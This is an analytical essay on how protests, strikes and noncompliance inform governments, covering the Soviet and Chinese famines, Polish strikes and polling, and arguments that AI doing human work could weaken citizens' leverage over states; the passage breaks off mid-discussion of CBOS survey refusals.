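# Protest, Strikes and Noncompliance as Information for Governments, and What Could Replace Them When AI Does the Work

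## What a government learns when people refuse to cooperate

Protest, strikes and noncompliance put pressure on a government, and they are also one way it learns that a policy is failing, often against its wishes. Economists and political scientists have long studied this second role, especially in dictatorships, where elections and newspapers provide little reliable information. Researchers on artificial intelligence have since begun to study it. Refusal works because governments depend on human labour, so a government whose offices, factories and army ran on machines might neither notice a refusal nor mind it.

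The Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, centred on the north-eastern province of Ituri. On 13 July dozens of staff at Rwampara General Hospital, including epidemiologists, case investigators, drivers and gravediggers, stopped work over unpaid salaries and bonuses and blocked the road to the building, according to the Associated Press' *Dozens at Ebola treatment center in northeast Congo go on strike* (2026). Officials blamed part of the delay on the closure of Bunia airport, which had held up funds, according to CIDRAP's *Ebola workers strike as CDC head says agency’s response will last months*. Later in July the prime minister, Judith Suminwa, toured the treatment centres and met staff who demanded their money in person. The operations manager of the response told Newsday (2026) that the problem was "being resolved" and that workers now received mobile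 money instead of cash. In early August staff protested again outside three treatment centres and said their pay was nearly three months late, according to Reuters' *Congo Ebola response hit by worker protests over late pay* (2026).

Somebody in the Congolese administration presumably knew all along that the money had not been paid. The government learned from the stoppage how badly the staff took this, and the news reached the prime minister, but payment did not follow quickly.

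The hospital staff's action was a form of noncooperation, which means withholding work, payment, obedience or public consent. In a protest, people object in public, usually by gathering. In a strike, workers stop work together to press a demand. Noncompliance means failing to do what a law or an official requires, such as paying a tax or following an order.

Strikers give up wages and may lose their jobs. Economists call such an act a costly signal, one that others believe because people who did not mean it would be unwilling to make the sacrifice. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice, such as an answer in an anonymous poll. It can be honest, but the listener has little way of telling. A government learns even less from what people say if it punishes criticism, because people then say in public what is safe instead of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this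 preference falsification. The more a ruler frightens people, the less the ruler knows about their opinions, a problem Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma.

Common knowledge is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Everyone in a town may hate the governor and suspect that their neighbours do too, without being sure that the neighbours know they feel the same way. A large protest in the town square can make this hatred common knowledge in an afternoon.

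### Informing, hurting and showing

Refusal has three effects that are easy to confuse. It informs the ruler, it hurts the ruler through lost output, lost revenue or orders that nobody carries out, and it shows citizens how many others agree with them. All three occurred in Ituri, where the prime minister heard the complaint, a hospital shut during an epidemic, and staff at other centres could see that colleagues had walked out.

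Protest and noncompliance can cost a government money, inform it of discontent, and show citizens how many others are discontented, but these effects don't always occur together. A shopkeeper who quietly understates the takings reduces tax revenue, but the neighbours see nothing and the tax office may assume it was a bad year. A Sunday march costs the state little beyond police overtime, but both ministers and marchers can count the crowd. A secret police report on grumbling in the factories informs only the ruler, which is why rulers like such reports. But the reports don't guarantee safety, since the East German and Bulgarian leaderships had plenty of them in 1989 and still fell.

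How much a government learns from a given act depends on how often people would do the same thing if nothing were wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new policy is doing serious harm. A petition that people can sign without effort or risk appears with probability 0.60 if the policy does harm and 0.40 if it does not, since people sign such petitions for all sorts of reasons. The probability of both harm and a petition is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and the probability of a petition without harm is 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, the petition raises the estimated chance of harm from 20% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%.

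A strike that costs the strikers a month's wages is rarer, with a probability of 0.30 if the policy does harm and 0.02 if it does not. If the government put the chance of harm at 20% before the strike, the same calculation now gives 0.06 divided by 0.076, or about 79%.

| What the government sees | Probability if the policy does harm | Probability if it does not | Revised chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
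| A free petition | 0.60 | 0.40 | 27% |
| A costly strike | 0.30 | 0.02 | 79% |
| No strike, where striking can work | 0.70 | 0.98 | 15% |
| No strike, where nobody would strike anyway | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

When there is harm, a strike is only half as likely as a petition, but it is stronger evidence of harm. A strike is 15 times as likely with harm as without it, while a petition is 1.5 times as likely. About seven petitions would be as strong evidence as one strike if they were independent of each other, but petitions on the same subject seldom are. Strikes let a government hear from people who can stop something that matters, but this makes dockers easier to hear than pensioners.

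The last two rows of the table matter most for what follows. As long as striking can work, a quiet year is mildly good news, and the estimate drops from 20% to 15%. But if the employer runs perfectly well without them, strikers would give up just as much as before with no chance of gaining anything, so people stay at work whether or not the policy harms them. Fear of the police has the same effect. A quiet year is then equally likely under a harmful policy and a harmless one, so the estimate should remain at 20%.

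If a government keeps interpreting quiet as it used to, its error will grow. After ten quiet years, if it treats each year as separate evidence, it will put the chance of harm below 1%, even though it has learned nothing. Some people may still strike out of anger or principle. If the chance of a strike falls tenfold, to 0.03 when there is harm and 0.002 when there isn't, the government can learn as much from each strike as before, but it will see only a tenth as many.

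### Why a government acts on what it learns

A government can know that a policy is doing harm and leave it in place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests why governments have so often responded to people's needs, and why they might stop. It uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and distinguishes two sources of it. The explicit source is people voting, complaining and campaigning. The implicit source is the state's need for people, since states have relied on their citizens for taxes, staff and soldiers. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues see this reliance as a key reason states became more responsive. A country that needed educated workers built schools, and one that needed a motivated army extended political rights. Even tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced,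 and dictators need at least the people who staff the security services.

If AI systems come to do much of the work, the argument goes, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and the state will have less reason to look after the people who used to provide it. At present, a government recruits its soldiers and police from the population, so it cannot treat that population too badly, and the soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance might also let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on anyone. People now write, interpret and enforce laws, with some discretion at each step, and machines could take over much of that work too.

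This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because rival states do, because it is cheaper than officials, and because AI systems do not build up power bases of their own. Public services might well improve, with less crime and petty corruption. Elections could continue while voters lost influence over government decisions. They do not think redistribution would solve the problem, because a state that handed out the wealth produced by AI would no longer depend on citizens for revenue, while citizens would depend on the state for their income.

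A narrower version of the argument, known as the intelligence curse, holds that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Its model is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people, though the record of such states is mixed and Norway is the standard exception. AI could be worse than oil in two respects. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners some reason to educate the population for other work, and extracting it takes workers, but neither need be true of AI. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. As a rough test, a rich democracy whose revenue from AI companies approached the oil figures would be well on the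 way to becoming a rentier state.

Proponents of the intelligence curse argument concede that some oil monarchies built welfare states because their rulers feared revolt. They doubt that this fear would have the same effect in a state with advanced AI, because the state could spot most threats early and a ruler can later take back concessions made under threat.

AI might also weaken states. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) see a risk that AI could push societies out of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, where state and society balance each other. Better surveillance could make a state despotic, while capable AI in the hands of private groups could leave it too weak to govern.

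More basically, critics doubt Kulveit and colleagues' starting claim that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with what people want. They can point to work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. If the American government attended so little to the majority while it still needed their work and taxes, there may be less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues imply. Many rulers, including those of slave societies, have also needed people's labour and treated them abominably.

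The objection weakens the claim that states are fairly aligned, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves soften in a footnote to "some degree of alignment". It does less damage to the rest of their case, which requires only that dependence on citizens has kept governments from behaving worse than they did. A government can ignore its citizens on most questions and still be unable to withstand a general strike. Whether dependence did much to restrain governments, compared with elections, courts and a free press, is an empirical question. Kulveit and colleagues conjecture that the implicit pressure "may be even more significant" than the explicit kind.

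### Two ways for refusal to stop working

Refusal can stop working for a population in two ways. One is loss of the signal, where refusal stops or is no longer visible, so the government doesn't learn of people's objections. The other is loss of the need to respond, where the government learns of the objections but refusal no longer harms it. A state that depends on its peasants' harvest but terrifies them into silence has lost the signal, though it still needs the peasants. An employer whose plant runs without the strikers can still see the pickets but no longer needs to respond.

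The two losses need different remedies. Better polling, or any other way of measuring discontent, could make up for a lost signal, but it would not help people whom the government can safely ignore. They would need some other power over it, such as a vote or a veto. Losing leverage also tends to cause the loss of the signal. In the worked example, workers stop calling strikes once a strike cannot win, so the government no longer faces the disruption or learns about the discontent behind it.

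By early 2026 AI had caused little of either loss, judging by employment. DEWR, Australia's employment department, found no broad upheaval in the labour market, although jobs in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. In the United States, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported that employment had fallen among young workers in exposed occupations such as customer service, but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same jobs. TechTarget's *Is AI replacing jobs?* reported that employers had cited AI in only 3% of the layoff plans announced since 2023. Models improved a good deal over the rest of the year, so these figures are best read as a starting point.

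Walkouts can still disrupt production in a heavily automated industry. When workers at Samsung Electronics skipped a night shift in April 2026 after a protest over pay, memory chip output fell by 18% and output at the foundry, which makes chips for other companies, fell by 58%. These are union figures, reported in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026).

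The Paris metro gives some idea of how automation can weaken a strike, though with a technology older than AI. Eight union confederations called a strike against the government's budget for 18 September 2025. *Cross-sector industrial action* (2025), from the metro's operator, RATP, forecast normal service on lines 1, 4 and 14. These are the only automatic lines, according to Sortiraparis' *September 18 strike*. Most of the other lines were to run between a half and a fifth of their trains, and many of these lines were to run only at rush hour. Their passengers could hardly miss the strike. Had every line been automatic, a drivers' strike would not have disturbed the government or anyone else.

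The closest thing to a documented case of generative AI keeping work going during a strike is at the Guardian, where nearly 500 journalists struck in December 2024 against the sale of its sister paper, the Observer. According to London Freelance Branch's *Reform needed at the Guardian*, a union representative said afterwards that the company had put out its skeleton website and paper with the help of an AI tool called Headline Helper, despite an agreement to consult staff first. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) notes that management disputes the details. Even in the union's account, the tool did a modest share of the work, and journalists found some of the headlines weird. The strike still had some force. It failed to stop the sale, which the company signed after the second strike day, but it won redundancy terms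 for staff who did not want to move.

The law on replacing strikers with software is unsettled. The International Labour Organization's Committee on Freedom of Association has long treated hiring replacements for strikers as a serious violation of freedom of association, except in essential services and acute national crises. It has not ruled on replacement by software. The labour lawyers Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the method of replacement should not matter, because the rule exists to stop a business from carrying on as if there were no strike.

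Employers may also bring in the software after a strike. In early 2026 about 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike, and automation was among their worries. When they returned, 12 nurses who reviewed insurance claims at Montefiore hospital in the Bronx had to use a tool called Datavant, which its maker describes as an AI platform. One of them told Prism (2026) that they assumed it was there to clear the backlog from the strike. They were still using it after the backlog was gone, and in July the hospital laid off all 12. Montefiore denies replacing them with the tool.

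## Collectivisation in the Soviet Union and China: revolt, silence and famine

Few governments have depended on their people's work as heavily as the Soviet government did in 1930 or the Chinese government did in 1958. Most people farmed, and their grain fed the cities and the army and paid for imported machinery. Both governments forced peasants into collective farms, where the state could take the grain more easily, and millions then starved in both countries. Soviet peasants had revolted on a huge scale before the famine, while Chinese peasants mostly had not.

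### The Soviet retreat of March 1930

The Soviet conflict began over prices. By September 1927 the secret police, the OGPU, had noticed that peasants were reluctant to sell grain. *The Rise and Fall of "the Extraordinary Measures," January-June, 1928* (Manning, 2001) lists the reasons the police gave, including that the state had recently cut its grain prices, peasants hoped prices would rise again, and there were few manufactured goods to buy. Some local party organisations asked for higher prices. In December the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, called price rises "intolerable" and banned further discussion of them.

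Officials then began to call it "hoarding" when peasants kept grain back for better times and "speculation" when they sold it privately for a higher price, according to *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement* (Viola, 2000). By early April 1928 the police had arrested more than 6,000 private traders. Moderates in the party leadership got the grain seizures suspended for a while that spring, and in July one of them, Nikolai Bukharin, warned the Central Committee that forcing peasants into communes would bring an insurrection. Within a year or so Stalin had defeated the moderates.

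Peasants revolted in the winter of 1929 to 1930, when party brigades pushed whole villages into collective farms and deported "kulaks", the party's name for better-off peasants and often for anyone who resisted. They rioted, attacked officials and slaughtered their animals to avoid handing them over. The OGPU, the political police, counted 1,307 mass disturbances in 1929 and 13,754 in 1930, mostly in the first five months. It also counted 13,794 acts in 1930 that it called terrorism. Almost 2.5 million people took part in the roughly 10,000 disturbances for which the police estimated a crowd. Viola (1998), in *Peasant Rebels Under Stalin*, ranks the revolt as the most violent and sustained resistance to the Soviet state since the civil war. According to *The Banality of Craziness*, a review of a published collection of OGPU documents, Viola warns that the documents stress class struggle and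 play down problems for which the OGPU was responsible.

These reports reached the Soviet leadership quickly. *Collectivisation, révoltes paysannes et politiques gouvernementales* (Graziosi, 1994) contains 17 of them, which the Ukrainian police sent in February and March 1930. On 2 March *Pravda* printed Stalin's *Dizzy with Success* (1930), which opened with the boast that half of all peasant farms had joined collectives by 20 February. Stalin then blamed local officials for using force and wrote that collective farms "must not be imposed by force" (quoted in *Collectivisation in Retreat*, Davies, 1980).

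Peasants took Stalin at his word and left the collectives. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class* reports that about 55% of households had enrolled by March, at least on paper. The Presidential Library's *The mass collectivization began in the USSR* gives the share of farms in collectives on 1 July as 23.6%. The Dmitriev Affair's *“Special” Settlements, 1930-1933* (2020) reports that eight million families left, which is consistent with a fall of that size among about 25 million peasant households. More than half of those who had joined left within a few months of being able to, so for a short time the government had an unusually good measure of how many had joined willingly.

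Riots and departures were credible signs of discontent, since people who took part risked exile or execution. They also threatened the harvest, because spring sowing was weeks away and the state could collect nothing in autumn from peasants who had not sown in April. The leadership had known of the discontent since 1927 without changing course for long, so the threat to the harvest probably did more than the news of discontent to cause the retreat.

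The retreat did not extend to the people who had resisted. During the campaign the police arrested 284,000 people in the kulak category they considered most dangerous, five times the original estimate, and their tribunals passed about 20,000 death sentences in 1930. Many others kept quiet. Hamilton College's *An excerpt from a secret Communist Party report on collectivization in Kazakhstan* includes an April 1930 digest of complaints to Moscow, in which letter-writers explained that "we are afraid openly to come forward".

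### Refusal as sabotage, 1932 to 1933

The harvest of 1930 was excellent, and Stalin declared the grain problem solved. According to Penner (1998), in *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33*, he then more than doubled grain exports over two years. The collectivisation drive resumed in 1931. Official figures, which historians dispute, put grain production at 83.5 million tonnes in 1930 and 69.9 million in 1932. Peasants had sown less land, later and with less seed. Andrew Cairns, a Scottish-Canadian wheat expert who toured the grain regions in 1932, compared a German-run farm in the Kuban with the Soviet state farm across the road. He estimated that the German-run field would yield about two tonnes a hectare and the state farm's field, which had thistles growing in it, between 0.1 and 0.2 tonnes.

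Penner shows that part of the shortfall came from farmers refusing to cooperate. The rest came from government policy. Farmers stole seed grain and worked slowly on farms they had not chosen to join, for pay that often did not arrive. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov complained to Stalin about the brutal grain collections, Stalin replied that the farmers were on an *ital'ianka*, a slow-down strike. Stalin was right that they were withholding work, but he treated this as an attack on the state when it was largely a response to hunger and the state's demands. In Penner's account, the party leadership saw the resistance as a declaration of war on the party, the cities and the Red Army.

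In August 1932 the government made theft of collective farm grain punishable by death, and in November Stalin called for a "crushing blow" against peasants who supported sabotage. Starving people began to leave Ukraine and the North Caucasus. On 22 January 1933 Stalin and the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, ordered officials to stop the exodus, which they said enemies of Soviet power had organised. By 13 March the police had detained 219,460 people and sent 186,588 of them home, many to villages without food.

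Bayes' rule helps to show how an official could keep believing in sabotage despite so much evidence of hunger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks a village is four times as likely to be hiding grain as to have none. Either kind of village would miss its quota, so the odds stay at four to one however many villages miss theirs. A search that finds no grain ought to lower the odds of sabotage, but it will not if the official concludes that the peasants have hidden the grain well. Flight ought to lower them too, because people with hidden grain have little reason to leave it, but it will not if the official assumes that enemies organised the flight. An official who reasons this way will not accept anything a hungry village does as evidence of hunger.

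Stalin retreated in 1930 but not in 1932, because by then the OGPU had deported or shot many of the people who might have led a second revolt, and resistance had shifted towards slow work and pilfering. These reduce the harvest but carry no explicit demand, and they look much the same whether the cause is hunger, anger or laziness. The government did make some concessions. In May 1932 it lowered the grain plan slightly and let peasants sell what was left at market prices, and in February 1933 it lent seed to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. By then the famine was under way, and between 6.7 and 8 million people died of it across the country.

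Historians still argue about how far Stalin intended the famine. Davies and Wheatcroft (2004), in *The Years of Hunger*, blame earlier policy and two bad harvests, which they attribute largely but not wholly to natural conditions. They find no evidence of a programme of genocide against Ukraine, where a leading Ukrainian historian estimates 3 to 3.5 million deaths. The Russian historians Viktor Danilov and Ilya Zelenin call it an "organised famine", though they accept that Stalin neither wanted nor expected one. Ukraine's parliament has declared it genocide. The dispute matters less for the question of information, because Davies and Wheatcroft are certain that Stalin knew the scale of the famine. The government had this information and still needed the peasants' labour, but it responded with force because it could still take most of the grain it wanted.

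### China: false harvests and hidden grain

China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly, began in 1958 and merged farms into huge "people's communes". Officials competed to report record crops. A village leader who reported honestly seemed backward next to a neighbour who exaggerated, and county and provincial officials had the same reason to inflate the figures further before sending them on. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and later settled on 200 million.

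The state based its demands on the inflated figures. When the grain did not arrive, anyone who believed the figures would naturally conclude that peasants were hiding it. Some were, so that they could eat. This noncompliance misled the government, because each discovery of buried grain made honest reports of shortage look like lies. In early 1959 Mao Zedong circulated a report from Guangdong province about hidden grain. He was fairly lenient at this point, conceding that villages had reason to hide grain from communes that seized it, and the party eased some of its demands.

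That summer the leadership met at Lushan. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter that criticised the Leap, including the habit of exaggeration. Mao had copies handed to the delegates, denounced Peng and dismissed him. A campaign against "right opportunists" followed and caught more than three million officials and party members. After that, any official who reported a shortage could be accused of the same offence as Peng. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province, officials searched houses and beat villagers to find grain that did not exist, and about a million people died there. The leadership did not retreat in earnest until late 1960, when it gave peasants back their private plots. It then imported grain.

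Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, compared food production per head with death rates across rural regions. They found that regions that grew more food had lower death rates in ordinary years but higher ones during the famine. On average, enough food was left in the countryside to prevent a severe famine, so the deaths must have come from its unequal distribution. In an early draft (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2010), they estimated that the 1959 harvest, though 13% smaller than the previous year's, was almost three times what was needed to prevent famine deaths.

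They trace the pattern to a procurement system that was progressive, taking a larger share from productive regions, and inflexible, because it relied on expected harvests and could not adjust to actual ones. An example, again with invented numbers, shows how this starves people on the best farmland first. Two regions have equal populations, and each person needs 160 kg of grain a year. The state plans to leave everyone 250 kg, but the harvest falls 20% short in both.

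| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Amount the state takes | 250 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Left to eat | 150 | 190 |

The productive region starves, although an even split would have given everyone 170 kg. The same percentage shortfall is a bigger loss in kilograms where the harvest is larger, and a fixed quota puts the whole loss on the farmers. If the state had learned of the shortfall in time, it could have prevented the deaths by cutting the productive region's quota by 20 kg per person and raising the other region's by the same amount. Meng and colleagues argue that the government could not easily collect this information and act on it. On this account, the government could have caused much of the famine even if no official had lied, though inflated reports would have made it worse.

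Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure the effect of officials' ambitions. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. The excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher under alternate members, which they linked to 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. These figures are no longer safe to use, because the American Political Science Review, in its *Expression of Concern* (2023), warned of possible errors that make the core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials ranked close to the line between the two groups and again found a difference in procurement. Career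 incentives may well have mattered, as the events after Lushan suggest, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

Soviet peasants revolted and still starved three years later, and Mao eased the policy in early 1959 without an uprising to force it. The comparison therefore does not show that Chinese peasants starved because they did not revolt. The two countries also differed in ways unrelated to protest. China harvested roughly 300 kg of grain per person in 1958, against more than 500 kg in the Soviet Union in 1930, so it had less to spare. The Chinese party was also better established in the villages, where it had handed out land less than ten years before. Comparing the Soviet Union in 1930 with the Soviet Union in 1932 removes most of these differences, but the deportations and weaker harvests still separate the two dates.

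### Repression and bad advice

Peng's dismissal is an example of a ruler punishing those best able to warn him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a rational dictator might end up with poor advisers, and mentions the Great Leap among its examples of disastrous decisions.

In their model a dictator may or may not be in danger of losing power and cannot tell which. A cautious policy is expensive but safe. A risky policy costs nothing, but brings the dictator down if the danger is real. An adviser receives a warning sign that is correct with probability θ, which runs from one half for an adviser who is guessing to 1 for one who is always right. An adviser who sees danger can report it and collect a wage, *w*. The alternative is to say that all is well, in the hope of a reward, *R*, from the opposition if the dictator falls, and at the risk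 of a punishment, π, if the dictator survives. If *q* is the probability of danger before any sign appears, lying pays when

*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ)] × (*w* + π).

If *q* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and π = 4, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will betray the dictator for any reward above about 1.6. One who is right only 60% of the time needs a reward above 4.3, because the warning may be false and the dictator may survive to take revenge. Less able advisers are more loyal because they are less sure of what they know.

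In the model, a dictator who kills rivals makes a challenge less likely in the next period but must expect to be killed if defeated. With more to lose, the dictator accepts worse advice in exchange for loyalty, and serious mistakes become more likely. For some values of the model's parameters, there is also a stable outcome without repression, in which defeated leaders survive and rulers can risk having competent advisers.

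Egorov and Sonin's model fits the two famines only in part. In the model, the adviser who lies is a traitor who wants the dictator to fall, whereas Chinese officials who reported imaginary harvests were mostly trying to please their superiors. Soviet officials did warn Stalin, so poor information cannot explain the decision to press on. Egorov and Sonin offer the Great Leap as an illustration and do not test the model against it. The model's most applicable point is that repression later harms the ruler as well as its victims, because it changes who is left to give advice.

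### Would a free press and elections have helped?

The economist Amartya Sen compared China with India and argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. The government and the public learn from newspapers that people are starving, and voters can punish a government that does nothing about it. The Soviet famine suggests that elections matter more, because Stalin already knew people were starving. He would have learned little from a free press, though everyone else would have learned about the famine. After Lushan, China's leaders had neither accurate information nor elections to fear, and a newspaper free to print real harvest figures might have saved a great many lives even without an election.

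India's history supports Sen. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule and wartime censorship, killed between two and three million people. India has had no famine on that scale since independence, despite severe droughts. When the rains failed in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government employed millions of people on public works so that they could buy food.

Some cases fit Sen's claim about democracy and famine less well. Ireland in the 1840s sent members to the parliament in London, and newspapers described the famine in detail, yet about a million people died. Few of them could vote, and the governments in London answered mainly to voters in Britain. Niger had an elected president and independent newspapers during its food crisis of 2005, and the president played the crisis down. Defenders of Sen can reply that Ireland was not a democracy and that the crisis in Niger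 was too small to count as a famine, but if they narrow the definitions to exclude each awkward case, the claim becomes true by definition. Very poor democracies were also rare before 1950, so there have been few chances for the claim to fail. It holds up well for famines that kill millions but less well for smaller ones.

Sen did not think democracy prevented hunger in general. Newspapers cover famines but seldom lead with children who die early because they never had enough to eat. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China and calculated that India's higher rate meant about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total.

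## Polish strikes from 1970 and the opinion polls that followed them

Polish workers struck over food prices in 1970, 1976 and 1980. In 1981 the army crushed Solidarity, the trade union that had grown out of the 1980 strikes, and in 1982 the government founded an institute to poll the public. Few historical cases come closer to testing whether polls can replace strikes, although the test was imperfect because workers struck again in 1988.

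### Why anyone strikes

Strikes puzzle economists because they make both sides poorer. If a firm and a union end a two-month strike by agreeing on a wage, both would have done better to agree on the same wage two months earlier. This is the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, who wrote about strikes in 1932. If a theory could correctly predict how each strike would end, the two sides could agree to that outcome and skip the strike.

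One possible explanation for strikes is that the firm knows how profitable it will be, while the union has to guess. Beth Hayes published an early model of this kind in 1984. A firm can say in the talks that it cannot afford higher wages, but a profitable firm would say the same. Cramton and Tracy explain in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that a strike helps the union tell the two apart, because a firm that can afford high wages settles early, while one that cannot prefers to endure the dispute and settle at a lower wage.

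In a made-up example, each worker brings in 4,000 a month after other costs at a prosperous firm and 3,000 at a struggling one. The contract runs for 24 months. The union cannot tell which kind of firm it faces, so it lets the firm choose between paying 2,800 a month from today and facing a four-month strike, then paying 2,600 a month for the remaining 20 months.

| Profit per worker over the contract | Settles today | Takes the strike |
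|---|---|---|
| Prosperous firm | 28,800 | 28,000 |
| Struggling firm | 4,800 | 8,000 |

The prosperous firm settles and the struggling firm accepts a strike, so the union learns which kind of firm it faces. But workers at the struggling firm earn 52,000 over the contract, when they could have earned 62,400 by asking for 2,600 at the start. The gamble is worth it only if the union thinks the firm is more than about 68% likely to be prosperous.

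By the second day, the firm's refusal to settle has shown that it is struggling, so both sides would gain by ending the strike at once. But if firms expect the union to give in that quickly, a prosperous firm will also refuse to settle, since it gains from holding out through any strike shorter than about 3.4 months. The strike therefore shows whether a firm is struggling only if the firm believes the union will carry it through.

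Other models explain the waiting differently. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three families of models with strike data from Canada and the United States. In screening models, the union tests the firm with its demands, as in the example. In signalling models, the firm delays its offer to show that it can't afford more. In models of attrition, each side waits for the other to give in. Strikes may not require private information. Fernandez and Glazer, in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, showed that a rational union and firm can go through several rounds of strikes even when both know everything relevant.

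If strikes reveal which firms are struggling, longer strikes should end in lower wages. Card (1990), in *Strikes and Wages*, tested this on a large sample of wage contracts and found no systematic relation between wages and strikes. Card, in *An Empirical Study of Strikes and Wages*, also found none among more than 2,000 contracts in Canadian manufacturing, and a strike in one round made no difference to the wage in the next. *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* reports some support for the theory from major American contract negotiations. Card and Olson (1992), in *Bargaining Power, Strike Duration, and Wage Outcomes*, found that longer strikes in the 1880s brought workers smaller settlements, though this was because workers were less likely to win longer strikes at all. There is little sign that strikes over pay usually reveal a firm's finances, although the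 theory explains how they could.

Strikes are also an incomplete record of disputes, because a factory can run normally while its workers and managers disagree. *Strikes and Holdouts* (1992) points out that American workers can stay at work under the old contract after it expires, an option earlier research had ignored.

In most of these models, the union learns about the firm. The theory has to be reversed for Poland, where the workers knew how badly a policy hurt them and the government had to find out. Card's data do not test this case. Complaints about the price of meat were weak evidence of hardship because people risked little by making them, whereas strikers lost pay and risked prison. Because the state owned the factories and set shop prices, workers who struck over the price of ham were objecting to government policy.

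### Three price rises

On Saturday 12 December 1970, the government of Władysław Gomułka announced higher prices for meat and many other foods. Shipyard workers in Gdańsk struck that Monday and marched on the party's offices. Soldiers fired on crowds in the Baltic ports and killed about 45 people, and Gomułka lost office within the week. His successor, Edward Gierek, went to the shipyards in January to ask the workers for help, but kept the new prices. Textile workers in Łódź, most of them women, then struck in February, and the government withdrew the increases.

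In June 1976 the prime minister, Piotr Jaroszewicz, proposed to raise the price of meat by an average of 69% and promised to consult the public. The next day workers at roughly a hundred plants went on strike. In Radom a crowd set fire to the party headquarters, and at the Ursus tractor works near Warsaw strikers blocked the railway. Jaroszewicz withdrew the plan on television that evening. The police beat many of the protesters and managers sacked them, which led a group of intellectuals to form a committee to defend the workers.

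The government tried again to raise prices on 1 July 1980, this time without an announcement. Strikes broke out in one town after another, and managers ended many of them with pay rises. On 14 August the Gdańsk shipyard joined in. Its workers remembered 1970 and stayed inside the gates, where soldiers could not easily shoot at them. A committee representing hundreds of workplaces drew up 21 demands, the first of which was for independent trade unions. The government signed an agreement on 31 August, and the new union, Solidarity, had nine and a half million members in 1981, according to Mason (1992), in *Public opinion in Poland's transition to market economy*. Szumilo, in *Ewolucja nastrojow spolecznych w Polsce*, judges that the strikes were foreseeable but that their scale surprised both the authorities and the public.

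Poland had polls throughout these years. Polish Radio and Television founded a polling centre, OBOP, in 1958, and it ran about 80 surveys in its first few years, according to *Public Opinion Surveys in Poland*. Whatever the government learned from these surveys, it still announced price rises that workers refused to accept. Strikes forced it to withdraw the first rise after nine weeks and the second after a day.

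The strikes showed ministers what people would not accept, very clearly so in 1976, but the government had no good way to find out what people would have accepted instead. The strikes were also no help with the budget. After 1976 the state held down food prices with growing subsidies, and shortages worsened. Dudek (2007), in *Kryzys systemu komunistycznego w Polsce lat osiemdziesiątych*, dates the mounting economic crisis from that year and argues that it had destabilised the party's rule by 1980.

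### The general's pollsters

General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who by then led both the party and the government, declared martial law on 13 December 1981. The authorities interned thousands of Solidarity's members and banned the union the following year. The party had lost its best source of unwelcome news, and in 1982 it founded the Centre for Public Opinion Research, CBOS. Its director was Stanisław Kwiatkowski, an army colonel and adviser to Jaruzelski. According to Szumilo, Jaruzelski was the first to read its reports, read them very closely, and used them to plan political strategy. CBOS kept many of its polls confidential. Propagandists used others to suggest that most people supported the government, until opinion turned too sharply against it.

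CBOS later published a selection of its reports, and their titles show what the leadership wanted to know. In 1983 CBOS asked about martial law and tried to hold a survey at the Ursus works on 31 August, the third anniversary of the Gdańsk agreement. In later years it asked about price rises, the party, the political opposition, a visit by the Pope, and the government's public gesture of sending blankets and sleeping bags to New York. In February 1987 a CBOS speaker also presented its findings on how Poles saw the economy to a conference at the Planning Commission, according to the centre's *Opinie o najważniejszych obecnie problemach oraz o potrzebach na przyszłość* (1987).

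Many people would not talk to CBOS at all. Lutyńska (1989) collected the proportion of people reached by an interviewer who openly refused an interview, in *Analiza odmów w polskich badaniach kwestionariuszowych w latach 1982-1985*.

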